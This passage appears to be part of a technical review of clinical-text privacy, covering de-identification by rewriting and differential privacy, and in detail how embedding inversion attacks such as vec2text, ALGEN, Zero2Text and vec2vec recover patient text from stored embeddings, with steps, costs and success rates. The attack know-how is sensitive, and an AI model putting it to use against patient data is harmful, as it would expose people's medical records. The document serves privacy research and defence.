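The 53 interviews were unusually easy to trace, so the counts overstate the risk for an average text. But a stronger model might identify speakers that these three missed, and AURA offers no formal guarantee. A hospital could run the model for AURA's first step on its own machines, but the web searches would still send the patient's details to a search company.

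Replacing true details with plausible false ones also gives only partial protection. When Wen and Li did this, the models' average accuracy halved, but several models still identified the speaker and attributed the contradictions to transcript errors.

### Differentially private rewriting

Some programs rewrite text with a mathematical limit on what the result can reveal. A random procedure is differentially private if changing one person's data, or in most text methods one word, can change the probability of any output by only a limited factor. For two inputs *x* and *x′* that differ in this way, and any output *y*, the rule is

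P(*y* | *x*) ≤ e^ε × P(*y* | *x′*)

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more randomness and stronger protection. At ε = 1, an output can be at most 2.7 times as likely with one original word as with another. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, and at ε = 25 it is about 72 billion, which guarantees almost no protection. When the limit applies to each word separately, the values of ε add up over a note, so the whole text has weaker protection than a single word.

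The program replaces each word with one drawn at random, favouring words that suit the context or have a similar meaning. Li and colleagues included one such program, DP-MLM, in their comparison. At ε = 10 the attacking models identified nobody, but the rewritten interviews contained none of the 4,758 fact pairs. At ε = 140 the models identified 4 to 10 speakers, and 59.3% of the pairs survived. AURA protected the speakers at least as well as DP-MLM did at ε = 140 and kept more of the content.

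Randomly replacing every word is especially dangerous in medicine. In an example from *DP-IPI* (Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), DP-MLM rewrote an invented admission note, changing "methadone", which the patient took to treat an opioid addiction, to "meth", and "54-year-old" to "young".

Their own method, DP-IPI, changes only the indirect identifiers, their term for details such as family circumstances, hobbies, times and criminal history. A trained model finds these passages, and DP-MLM then rewrites the words in them. This leaves most of the medical content unchanged.

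The researchers tested DP-IPI on notes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified hospital records. Their simulated attacker had a short biography of each patient and tried to match it to the right note. With 500 candidates, the attacker was right 99.3% of the time on the original notes and 8% to 14% after rewriting. With 50 candidates, the rate fell from 99.6% to between 26% and 28%.

Those drops are large, but random guessing would succeed only 0.2% and 2% of the time. Also, a language model wrote the biographies from the notes, under instructions to extract indirect identifiers, so the attacker relied on the kinds of detail that DP-IPI rewrites. A real attacker might instead know the diagnosis, which the method leaves unchanged. Baroud and colleagues acknowledge that their method protects much less against an attacker who has full texts.

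DP-IPI kept the notes useful for prediction. A model predicting deaths in hospital scored 76.1 on the original notes, where guessing would score 50. It scored 75.1 to 75.8 on the DP-IPI notes and 66.8 to 73.2 on notes in which DP-MLM had rewritten every word.

A method with good average results can still make a serious error. In the invented admission note, DP-IPI changed a patient's history of smoking a pack of cigarettes a day for 30 years to "Alcohol 1ppd x 50 months". The patient had a chronic lung disease, and a doctor who read the new version would miss the disease's most likely cause.

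DP-IPI would probably also leave the ferry collision in the falconer's note. Its detector found 94% of indirect identifiers overall, but only 37% of those labelled "circumstances", the category most likely to include an accident. The 37% figure is rough because the test had only 30 examples of that category.

The formal privacy guarantee adds little here because Baroud and colleagues used high ε values, from 25 to 100 per word, and the guarantee covers only the words that the program rewrites. The results come from scrambling the right passages.

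### The Dutch comparison

Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tested similar methods on 102 intensive-care notes from the Netherlands: redaction with a name-recognition program, redaction with language models, random word replacement, and combinations of these. They compared the results with the work of two people who had spent more than 47 hours removing the identifiers by hand.

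Only a language model followed by word replacement left less than 10% of the identifiers in the text, but word replacement badly damaged the notes. The researchers trained a program on each version of the notes and tested it on the originals in two tasks: labeling drugs and disorders, and deciding whether a drug had caused a disorder or was a treatment for it. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

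| Notes used for training | Drugs and disorders | Links between them |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Redacted by a language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Best result with word replacement | 0.51 | 0.33 |

The two best results with word replacement came at ε = 512, although Miranda and colleagues say the theoretical protection fades above ε = 10. At 512, the notes lost much of their clinical value and the privacy guarantee meant almost nothing. The researchers still recommend redaction followed by word replacement for sharing notes. For a hospital that wants a useful answer about one patient, careful redaction under a contract looks like the better choice.

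The scores measure how well the notes serve as training material, so they may not predict how well a strong model would interpret a single altered note. Such a model might recover the original meaning of a garbled sentence, or it might treat a wrong drug name as correct.

### Changing the story

Some patients can be recognised from the sequence of events in their lives. Psychiatric notes are the clearest case because the history is part of the diagnosis. *Anonpsy* (Lim and Kim, 2026) describes a program that converts a case history into a graph, where each point is a symptom, diagnosis, treatment or past event and each line is a relation such as "treatment of". The program then changes the patient's age, sex, test values and the situations in which symptoms arose, but keeps the diagnoses, the order of events and the causal links. A language model writes a new narrative from the altered graph.

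Five psychiatrists compared Anonpsy's rewrites with those the same language model produced without a graph. They read 10 original cases and both rewritten versions of each, then rated the risk that someone could recognise the patient, from 1 (lowest) to 5. The mean rating was 1.54 for Anonpsy and 2.80 for plain rewriting. They judged the plain version closer to the original in 41 of the 50 comparisons.

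This is modest evidence. The 50 ratings come from only five people and 10 cases, and the psychiatrists gave impressions instead of trying to find anyone. The cases came from a published teaching book rather than hospital files, which are often shorter and messier.

Psychiatrists also judged that the original diagnosis still fitted 90% of Anonpsy's versions, compared with 96% of the originals and 96% of the plain rewrites. Lim and Kim found no statistically significant difference, but a test this small could easily miss a real one.

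The highest rating for any Anonpsy version was 3. Only one case received a 3 from two psychiatrists, and both cited its rare diagnosis, Lyme disease, explaining that clinicians remember such patients by the disease. The falconer's acromegaly would cause the same problem, because Anonpsy keeps the diagnosis.

### What the doctor loses

Even ordinary redaction removes medical facts by mistake. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) took 500 wrong deletions from each of several systems. A physician and a computer scientist decided which ones affected clinical information. For the language model Llama 3.3, 89 of the 500 did so in referral letters to rheumatologists and 252 in hospital discharge summaries. Physicians rated about three-quarters of those losses as having a high clinical impact.

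These figures are shares of the mistakes, so estimating the loss in a typical letter also requires the number of mistakes. Llama wrongly removed about 12 words or word fragments per referral letter, which works out to about two clinically relevant losses. ClinicalBERT, a small model trained on medical text, combined with Presidio had a much lower share of clinically relevant errors, at 14 in 500. But the combination made so many more wrong deletions that its clinically relevant losses work out to about four per letter.

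Aghakasiri and colleagues also found that an existing automatic check measured these losses poorly. The check compares the diagnosis codes that a program predicts from a note before and after redaction. Privacy rewriting targets details such as a patient's job or family situation, which can affect treatment without changing any code.

Deliberate rewriting removes such details even when it works correctly. A cautious version of the falconer's note might read:

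> The patient is a woman in her fifties who has a long-term hormonal condition and works with animals in the north-eastern United States. She attended a clinic in early 2026 after a transport accident.

This wording would hinder an attacker, but an outside model that received it would also give a doctor worse advice.

The most serious loss is the specific diagnosis. Acromegaly can enlarge the tongue and throat tissues, which makes it harder to insert a breathing tube, and it raises the risk of heart disease, diabetes and sleep apnoea. If the patient needed an operation after the collision, nothing in the phrase "a long-term hormonal condition" would prompt the model to warn the anaesthetist.

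"Works with animals" hides her contact with birds, which can cause lung infections and allergic lung disease. A model asked about a persistent cough might suggest farm dust or cats instead. "Transport accident" usually suggests a road crash, so the model might not ask whether she had been in cold water or had inhaled any. The broader age and date probably matter least, as long as the note still says how long ago the accident happened.

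False details would be riskier than vague ones. A note that falsely described the patient as a 49-year-old dog trainer from Oregon who was hurt in a bus crash would read normally, and nothing in it would alert the model or a second doctor to the changes. Such text can be suitable for teaching or testing software, but it should not guide a real patient's care.

The clinic can choose which details to make vaguer for each task. A model hardly needs the patient's occupation or the cause of her injury to turn the note into a polite referral letter, and staff can restore both afterwards from the original. For treatment advice, the clinic would have to keep acromegaly in the text and accept that an insurer could still recognise her. Restoring the other details afterwards would not correct advice based on the vaguer note.

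## Reconstructing text from an embedding

Rewriting a note protects the words in a prompt, but a hospital that uses retrieval also stores its notes as embeddings, often on another firm's computers. People often assume that embeddings need less protection than the notes themselves.

In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) reject the tempting idea that sharing an embedding is "safer" than sharing the text. The idea is easy to understand, because the line about the falconer becomes a list of perhaps 768 or 1,536 small decimals, and no single number stands for her name or her disease.

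Some services are built on the assumption that embeddings do not reveal the underlying text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes hosted vector databases that receive only embeddings. The customer keeps the text, and the host answers each search with the number of the best-matching passage, which the customer's software then looks up. Because the host never receives readable text, a hospital may see little reason to ask how the host protects its backups.

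### Inversion as a search

Vector databases commonly compare embeddings by cosine similarity, cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). For example, if *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, 3), the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the denominator is 25 and the similarity is 0.96. A vector compared with itself has a similarity of 1. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have many more numbers.

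An attacker can use this score to check guesses. Suppose that the attacker has stolen an embedding *e* and can run the embedding model *f* that produced it. For a commercial model, that takes only an account. Inversion is then a search for the text whose embedding is closest to the stolen one:

*x̂* = argmax over *x* of cos(*f*(*x*), *e*)

Here "argmax" means the text *x* with the highest score. If a guess scores exactly 1, it is almost certainly the original, because two different texts rarely have the same embedding. The web-searching agents that tried to name people had no comparable way to check their answers.

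The attacker needs a way to produce good guesses because there are too many possible texts to try them all. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible texts of 32 tokens.

An embedding may not contain the whole text. Many embedding models average the vectors for all the tokens into one, which could erase details. An embedding has enough capacity for a short text, though. Specifying 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes about 480 bits, and 768 numbers at the usual 32-bit precision hold more than 24,000 bits. Only experiments can show how much of the text an embedding model preserves.

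### From loose words to whole sentences

Song and Raghunathan trained a model to predict the words in a sentence, but not their order, from the sentence's embedding. They trained it on the embeddings of hundreds of thousands of sentences and tested it on 100,000 new sentences from books. Across four embedding models, their better method had F1 scores between 55% and 74%. When they trained it on Wikipedia instead of books, the scores fell by less than five points, so an attacker may not need examples of the kind of text they hope to recover.

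A simple classifier could also identify a sentence's author from its embedding. With 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, it did so 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods based on writing style. In a hospital, the same technique might link an unsigned note to the doctor who wrote it.

An attacker who recovers a set of words may still not know what the text meant. For example, "mother", "patient", "acromegaly" and "healthy" don't show who has the disease. Li, Xu and Song (2023) also found in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* that the earlier attacks mostly recovered common words, such as "the" and "to".

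The generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA) produces whole sentences from embeddings. The attacker trains GPT-2, a text-generating model, to take the embedding as input where the first word would normally go. The model predicts the sentence one token at a time from the embedding and the tokens it has already produced.

GEIA recovered about 40% of the names of people, places and other specific things in short chat messages, and about 15% in sentences from Wikipedia. The earlier attacks recovered less than 3% in either. But GEIA often produced the right kind of sentence with the wrong details. Given the embedding of a question about the population of Fresno, it did not produce the city's name in 7 of 10 attempts.

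In *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests and got nearly the same results for GEIA. The older attacks did better than Li and colleagues had reported, and one of them slightly beat GEIA's F1 score on the Wikipedia sentences. GEIA was still much better at recovering names, which matter more for patient privacy than words such as "the".

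### How vec2text works

GEIA makes only one attempt to reconstruct the text. Vec2text, an attack designed by Morris and colleagues, checks its attempt against the stolen embedding and tries again.

1. The attacker runs several million ordinary texts through the embedding model and keeps each text with its embedding.
2. The attacker trains a language model on these pairs to produce a text from an embedding. Given the stolen embedding *e*, this model produces a first guess.
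3. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model, which returns the guess's own embedding, *ê*.
4. A second trained model, the corrector, receives *e*, *ê*, the difference *e* − *ê* and the words of the guess. It produces a revised guess.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 for up to 50 rounds.

The corrector is a language model, so it takes a sequence of tokens as input, not a list of numbers. A small network converts each of the three lists into 16 token-like inputs. With a guess of 32 tokens, the corrector receives 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 inputs.

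Most of the attack's accuracy comes from re-embedding each guess. In one comparison, the attack recovered 52.0% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, while a version that revised its guesses without re-embedding them recovered 4.2%. The quality of the first guess hardly mattered. After 20 rounds, the attack recovered 50.0% of texts when Morris and colleagues started from random tokens and 51.6% when they started from the trained model's guess.

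An attacker who refines only one guess can get stuck on a wrong one. Vec2text can avoid this with beam search, which keeps several guesses in each round. If it keeps eight, the corrector proposes eight revisions of each, and the attacker embeds all 64 and keeps the eight closest to *e*. Fifty rounds for a 32-token text would need about 3,200 embedding requests, which would cost about one cent at OpenAI's 2023 price of $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens.

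Vec2text needs newly trained models for each embedding model it attacks, although *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes an attack that does not.

### One round on the falconer's note

The table shows how one round might go for a line from the invented note. The guesses and scores are made up for illustration.

| Stage | Text | Similarity to the stolen embedding |
|---|---|---|
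| Original, which the attacker cannot see | Helen Tolliver is a 52-year-old woman with acromegaly, a falconer from Aldermere, Vermont. | 1.00 |
| First guess | Helen Oliver is a 55-year-old woman with acromegaly, a farmer from Vermont. | 0.88 |
| After one correction | Helen Tolliver is a 52-year-old woman with acromegaly, a falconer from Aldermore, Vermont. | 0.98 |

The first guess has the right subject but the wrong surname, age and occupation, and it omits the town. The attacker can tell from its score of 0.88 that something is wrong, but not what. The difference *e* − *ê* carries more information. None of its numbers means "bird", but the corrector was trained on a very large number of wrong guesses paired with the correct text, and has learned which changes in wording tend to remove a difference like this one. After the correction, only the spelling of the town is wrong.

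Morris and colleagues recovered a Wikipedia sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass in four rounds. The first guess scored 0.85 and had the wrong date and place of birth. The second scored 0.99 and had the right year, but the day and town were still wrong. The third also scored 0.99 and was missing only a comma, and the fourth matched the original. An attacker who stopped at 0.99 could therefore have the wrong date of birth.

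### Results on Wikipedia and web pages

Morris and colleagues attacked two embedding models, the publicly downloadable GTR-base and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The table shows the share of texts that vec2text recovered with every token correct.

| Embedding model and text | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 0.0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
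| ada-002, web passages, about 32 tokens | 0.0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| ada-002, web passages, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

On the Wikipedia texts, the method behind GEIA recovered none exactly, and neither did Song and Raghunathan's.

Exact recovery becomes harder with length partly because there are more tokens to get right. If vec2text made independent errors at the same rate per token in both ada-002 tests, its exact-recovery rate would fall from 60.9% at 32 tokens to about 28% at 81. It actually fell to 8.0%, so each token was also harder to recover from a longer passage, at least with the separate model that Morris and colleagues trained for longer text.

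The 8.0% understates what an attacker would learn. On the 81-token passages, the F1 score for individual tokens was still 84%. A reconstruction with most of the words right could easily include "acromegaly", "falconer" and "Vermont", and those three words might be enough to identify the patient.

The attack did less well on passages about subjects unlike those in its training texts, and most of these passages were also longer. On biomedical passages of about 127 tokens, the token F1 score was 59.5%. Morris and colleagues did not test anything longer than 128 tokens.

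### The test on clinical notes

Vec2text's clinical test used a version of MIMIC-III, the public collection of de-identified hospital records, in which fake names replace the removed ones. Lehman, Jain and colleagues prepared this version in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), drawing first names from US Social Security lists and surnames from the census.

Morris and colleagues cut each note to 32 tokens, kept only those that contained a name, and embedded them with GTR-base. They had trained the attack on Wikipedia rather than on clinical notes.

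| What the attack recovered | First guess | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| First name | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| Last name | 27.8% | 95.3% |
| Full name | 10.8% | 89.2% |
| Whole text, exactly | 0.0% | 26.0% |

Vec2text recovered names much more often than whole texts. In one note about a baby on a ventilator, it kept the main clinical fact but scrambled the abbreviations and changed the surname from "Arntson" to "Arpson". That surname would count as a failure in the test, but an attacker with a list of the hospital's patients could probably guess the right one.

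The attack did best on general words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst on detailed clinical terms such as "hypoxic" (short of oxygen). It might therefore recover the falconer's name more reliably than her diagnosis. But Morris and colleagues found that vec2text generally recovers common words better than rare ones, and Lehman and colleagues had used only surnames that appear at least 400 times in the census data. The attack may do worse on real patients with much rarer names.

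The 89.2% figure applies only to passages that contain a name, and many notes do not. Lehman and colleagues examined 1.2 million MIMIC-III notes about patients whose names appeared somewhere in their records, and only 10.2% of those notes mentioned the patient's name. The risk would be much higher at a hospital that puts the name at the top of every note, or whose software adds it to every passage before embedding.

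Lehman and colleagues had created the names to test whether a language model trained on hospital notes would reveal which patients had which conditions. Their simple tests were worse at predicting a patient's conditions than ranking the conditions by how common they were. An embedding is an easier target because it represents a single passage, whereas the model was trained on more than a million notes.

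Inversion can recover at most the text that the hospital embedded. If the hospital redacts a note before embedding it, even a perfect attack recovers only the redacted note, and the attacker still has to identify the patient from what is left. Any name that the redaction software misses is embedded too, so an attack could recover it.

### Repeating the experiments

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran vec2text with its developers' released models and closely matched two of the main results. They recovered 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia texts exactly, compared with 92.0% in the original study, and 8.1% of the 81-token web passages, compared with 8.0%.

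Seputis and colleagues could not match the 60.9% reported for ada-002 on short texts. They got 4.8%, but they had to use the model for texts of up to 128 tokens because the developers had never released the one trained for short texts. The 60.9% therefore remains unconfirmed but not refuted. The test showed that a vec2text model can do badly on texts much shorter or longer than those it trained on, so an attacker who does not know how long the stolen passages are might need several versions trained on different lengths.

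On other kinds of text, they came close to the original scores for several collections but fell well short for others. On the biomedical passages, the token F1 score was 42.7%, compared with the original 59.5%. They suggest that the original team may have used versions of the model with more training, and sometimes tested as few as 90 texts. The lower score is a reason for caution about how well the attack works on medical language. They did not repeat the test on clinical notes, so the 89.2% for full names comes from a single experiment.

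Seputis and colleagues also tried the attack on real passwords from a 2015 leak, 1,000 at each of three difficulty levels. From ada-002 embeddings they recovered 36% of the easy passwords, such as "josue12", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. Like a password, a medical record number has no meaning that a language model could use to guess it, so it might also be recoverable from an embedding, although a number inside a sentence is probably harder to recover than a password embedded alone.

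The attack weakened when they added random noise to the embeddings or stored the numbers less precisely.

### Commercial models in 2026

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes tested vec2text on two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They trained the attack on web passages and tested it on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. They counted a reconstruction as exact if it matched the original, ignoring capitalization and spaces at either end.

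| Type of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The same instructions, reworded | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

For the health-related texts, Elaasar and Lopes used keywords such as "symptom" and "surgery" to select prompts that people might give a chatbot, rather than clinical notes. Many of these prompts probably follow a standard pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of", which would make them easier to reconstruct. Clinical notes have stock phrases too, but they also contain abbreviations, names and measurements that these prompts mostly lack.

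Elaasar and Lopes measured how close the reconstructions were in meaning to the original text, and the health-related prompts scored 97.9 out of 100 with OpenAI's model. They did not measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details. A high similarity score can hide important errors. In one example, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults came back as a question about its symptoms and treatment. A similar error in a patient's note could change a date or a drug dose while the overall meaning still looked nearly right.

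The attack in these tests was also fairly weak, with at most five rounds of correction and no beam search. It recovered only 9.0% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base, while Morris and colleagues had recovered 92.0% from the same model. The two experiments used different training texts and different lengths, which may also have contributed to the gap. But beam search alone had raised the original result from 40.6% to 92.0%, so an attacker using more computing time could probably beat 47.4%.

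The percentages are therefore a poor guide to which embedding model is safest. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once and tried only one kind of attack, and they say their results are not a general ranking.

Rewording an instruction before embedding it only slightly reduced how often the attack recovered the exact text. Exact recovery here meant recovering the new wording, so a hospital that rewrites its notes first would still protect any detail the rewriting removes.

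The privacy risk from a clinic's database depends heavily on the length of its passages. Retrieval software may embed hundreds of tokens at a time, and none of these experiments tested passages that long. A list of current diagnoses or a reason for an appointment may be much shorter, as are the questions that doctors type into the search box. If a doctor at Larch Street Clinic searches for "Tolliver acromegaly anaesthetic risk", a database host that receives only embeddings will receive an embedding of that question. The question is short enough for vec2text to have a reasonable chance of recovering it.

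## What an attacker needs to invert an embedding

To use vec2text, an attacker must know which embedding model produced the stolen embeddings, be able to run that model, and train an inverter for it. Later attacks drop one or more of these requirements, usually with some loss of accuracy. The risk to a hospital therefore depends on what the people and firms that might gain access to its database can obtain.

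| What the attacker has besides the embeddings | How the attack works | Who might be in this position |
|---|---|---|
| An account with the embedding provider and a few days of computing | Trains an inverter on millions of public texts | The database host, or an intruder with a stolen backup |
| Some notes together with their embeddings | Converts the hospital's embeddings into a kind the attacker can already invert | An insider, or a host that also stores some of the notes |
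| An account with the embedding provider | Has a language model guess the text and checks each guess | The same host or intruder, without the training |
| Nothing else | Works out a conversion from the pattern of distances between embeddings | Someone who finds or buys a bare file of embeddings |

The embedding provider is not in the table because it has already received the notes as readable text. Inversion matters for the provider only if it deletes the text and keeps the embeddings, in which case it could run its own model as often as it liked.

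An intruder may also find embeddings of notes that the hospital thought it had deleted. *Soft deletion* marks an entry as removed without erasing it. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that soft-deleted embeddings can still be reconstructed in databases that use HNSW, a common index that links each embedding to its near neighbours.

### An account and a trained inverter

Elaasar and Lopes trained their inverters on about 8.8 million public web passages of at most 128 tokens. At OpenAI's 2023 price, embedding them once would cost at most $113. Training the inverter for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, or roughly 308 processor-hours. If a processor rents for $1 an hour, the attack costs a few hundred dollars. The attacker can then reuse the inverter on any hospital's embeddings from that model.

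Vec2text still queries the embedding model while it refines each guess, so the provider could in principle notice the traffic. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that makes no queries while inverting an embedding. It starts with 32 blanks and fills in all the positions together, revising them over eight passes guided by the stolen embedding. The attacker needs the embedding model beforehand to create training examples, and must train a separate inverter for each embedding model.

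This attack got 81.3% of tokens right on one embedding model and between 75% and 79% on two others. At 81.3%, about 26 tokens in a 32-token text are correct. If errors fell at random, about one text in 1,000 would have no errors. Errors usually cluster, so the true share of error-free texts is probably higher. But a text with six wrong tokens could easily have the wrong surname or dose.

### Notes with their embeddings

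An attacker cannot query a model that a hospital has trained itself and keeps private, but a few leaked notes with their embeddings can make up for this. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) suggests several ways embeddings could leak: a user might extract them through an API, an intruder might intercept traffic between an AI agent and the database, or an insider might leave the database open. A patient might supply the matching text, since patients can get copies of their own notes. If the stolen entries carry patient numbers, the patient could match some of those notes to their embeddings.

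In ALGEN, the attacker first trains a model to turn embeddings into text, using public text and their own embedding model. They then compute a conversion from the hospital's embeddings to their own, apply it to the stolen embeddings, and use the trained model to turn the results into text.

The second step needs only ordinary least squares. Each row of *V* is the hospital's embedding of a leaked text, and the same row of *A* is the attacker's embedding of that text. The attacker finds the matrix *W* that brings *VW* as close as possible to *A*. The solution is *W* = *V*⁺*A*, where *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the hospital's model gave (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two texts while the attacker's gave (0, 1) and (1, 0). *W* would then swap the two numbers in every stolen embedding.

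Chen and colleagues scored the results with Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words two texts share in the same order. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46 on six embedding models, including 41 on both OpenAI models. Vec2text scored under 20 when trained on the same number of pairs. ALGEN scored only 54 even on embeddings from the attacker's own embedding model, so the attacker's text-writing model limits its performance.

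A single leaked pair reveals very little, although Chen and colleagues say it is enough for a partly successful attack. The attack scored about 10 with one pair, compared with 7 when random numbers replaced the embeddings. With 30 pairs it scored more than 20.

In these tests, the leaked texts and the target texts came from the same collection of web pages. In *Zero2Text*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave ALGEN 1,000 web texts with their embeddings and tested it on medical research abstracts, where it scored only 14 to 15. An outsider with a few unrelated texts and their embeddings would therefore do much worse than an insider who can copy real notes from the same clinic.

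*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) describes an earlier attack that also avoids querying the hospital's model. The attack uses several thousand leaked pairs to train an imitation of that model. When Kim and colleagues gave the attack only 1,000 pairs, it scored between 5 and 8.

### Queries without training

An attacker who wants to read a few embeddings may not need to train a model. ZSinvert, the attack in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, uses an existing language model to write a rough guess, then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects it, keeping the versions whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. It recovers the main meaning of a text more reliably than the exact wording.

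Zero2Text builds its guess one token at a time. A small language model proposes possible next tokens, and the attacker's own embedding model embeds each of the resulting texts. The attack sends a sample of them to the hospital's embedding model and uses the answers to fit a conversion like ALGEN's, which it updates at every step. It can then estimate how close the other candidates are without paying to embed them. It ranks the candidates by

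score = *z*(language model's rating) + *c* × *z*(estimated similarity to the stolen embedding)

Here *z* puts both quantities on the same scale, and *c* rises as the conversion becomes more accurate, so the language model's estimate of how natural the text sounds counts for more at the start.

The attack used about 2,180 queries per embedding, totaling 13,900 tokens, which cost about a seventh of a cent at OpenAI's 2023 price. Inverting 100,000 embeddings this way would take 218 million queries, so a thief with a whole database would probably do better to train an inverter.

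Kim and colleagues tested inversion attacks on 200 medical abstracts embedded with text-embedding-3-small. Zero2Text scored 25.6 on Rouge-L, ALGEN 14.2 and vec2text 8.5. The comparison is unfair to vec2text, which had 1,000 training examples instead of the millions its designers used. An attacker can make such examples for a commercial model, although Kim and colleagues treat them as leaked data that would be hard to obtain.

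A score of 25.6 also falls short of recovering the full text. The reconstructions' embeddings had an average similarity of only 0.69 to the stolen ones. In one example from a general web collection, Zero2Text correctly named a communication protocol and its use in building automation but missed the reference to heating and ventilation. If it did as well on the falconer's note, it might recover the disease and the occupation but get the date wrong. Kim and colleagues also did not test it on clinical notes, which are less tidy than published abstracts.

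### Embeddings from an unknown model

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method designed for an attacker who has a file of embeddings but does not know which model produced them. Two models give the same text quite different numbers, but they tend to agree on which texts are alike. In either model, the falconer's note should lie closer to another note about acromegaly than to one about a broken wrist. Vec2vec uses this agreement to match one model's embeddings to another's, much as someone could line up two maps without place names by comparing the distances between towns.

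The attacker produces a second set of embeddings by running public text through a known model. The two sets need not have any texts in common. Vec2vec then trains a network that converts embeddings from either model into a shared form, and from the shared form into either model's own. Let *F* be the conversion from the unknown model to the known one, *G* the conversion back, and *R* the path from a model to the shared form and back to the same model. Training penalises three kinds of error:

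- **Reconstruction:** an embedding *x* should survive the trip to the shared form and back, so the penalty is |*R*(*x*) − *x*|².
- **Round-trip consistency:** converting *x* to the other model and back should return *x*, so the penalty is |*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*|².
- **Preserved distances:** pairs of texts that are close together in one model should stay close together after conversion.

A network that left every embedding unchanged would satisfy all three. Vec2vec therefore also trains a second network to distinguish converted embeddings from genuine ones, and trains the converter to produce embeddings that the second network classifies as genuine. When Jha and colleagues removed either the round-trip penalty or the distance penalty for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

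Accuracy here means how often a converted embedding was closer to the correct text's embedding than to any of 8,191 others. It ranged from 82% to 100% on the kind of text used for training, and from 1% to 60% on MIMIC-III hospital records for models of unrelated design.

### What vec2vec recovered from hospital records

Jha and colleagues then tested whether the converted embeddings revealed patients' diseases. They took 8,192 MIMIC-III records and 2,673 disease descriptions, and embedded the descriptions with the known model. For each record, they picked the ten descriptions closest to its converted embedding and counted a success if at least one was correct. They also ran the test on the unconverted embeddings.

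| Model that made the embeddings | Known model | Success after conversion | Success without conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | GTR | 19% | 11% |
| GTR | GTE | 28% | 5% |
| GTR | E5 | 9% | 9% |
| GTE | E5 (related) | 37% | 63% |
| Stella | GTE (related) | 90% | 98% |

Conversion helped in 12 of the 14 pairings of unrelated models, but the success rate never exceeded 36%. Unconverted embeddings did better in all six pairings of related models, which share an underlying design. The 90% in the last row is therefore weak evidence of what vec2vec adds, because an attacker could have reached 98% without it.

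One correct description in ten is also a low bar because an intensive-care record may mention many conditions. If a record had 20 of the 2,673, ten random picks would include a correct one about 7% of the time. The correct pick could also be a common condition such as high blood pressure, which would tell the attacker much less than acromegaly would.

In the same test, the attack succeeds more often if the attacker knows which model the hospital uses. When Jha and colleagues embedded the records and the descriptions with the same model, the success rate was between 76% and 100%, depending on the model. This attack needs no inverter. The attacker embeds a list of diseases once and compares it with every stolen embedding, as the hospital's own search does. Someone who suspected that Helen Tolliver was a patient could embed "Helen Tolliver, acromegaly" and look at the closest entries.

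Jha and colleagues also ran ZSinvert on converted embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. They report that, with the best pairing of models, it extracted information from 80% of them, or 40 emails. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. In one example, the original email said an expense report was ready for approval, and the reconstruction mentioned an upcoming expense statement. That reveals the email's topic, but it is far from recovering a patient's note.

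Vec2vec also needs a lot of embeddings. Accuracy for one pair of models was 92% with a million, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000, so a small clinic's database might not hold enough. Training usually took between one and seven days. Only 3 of 15 training runs succeeded for a pair of unrelated models, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. An attacker without the original texts could not measure accuracy and would have to judge from indirect signs which runs had worked.

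The heavy computation and instability of vec2vec may not protect hospitals for long. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces its network with a single linear conversion that takes far less computation, is more stable, and matches or exceeds the original's accuracy.

### Finding out which model a hospital uses

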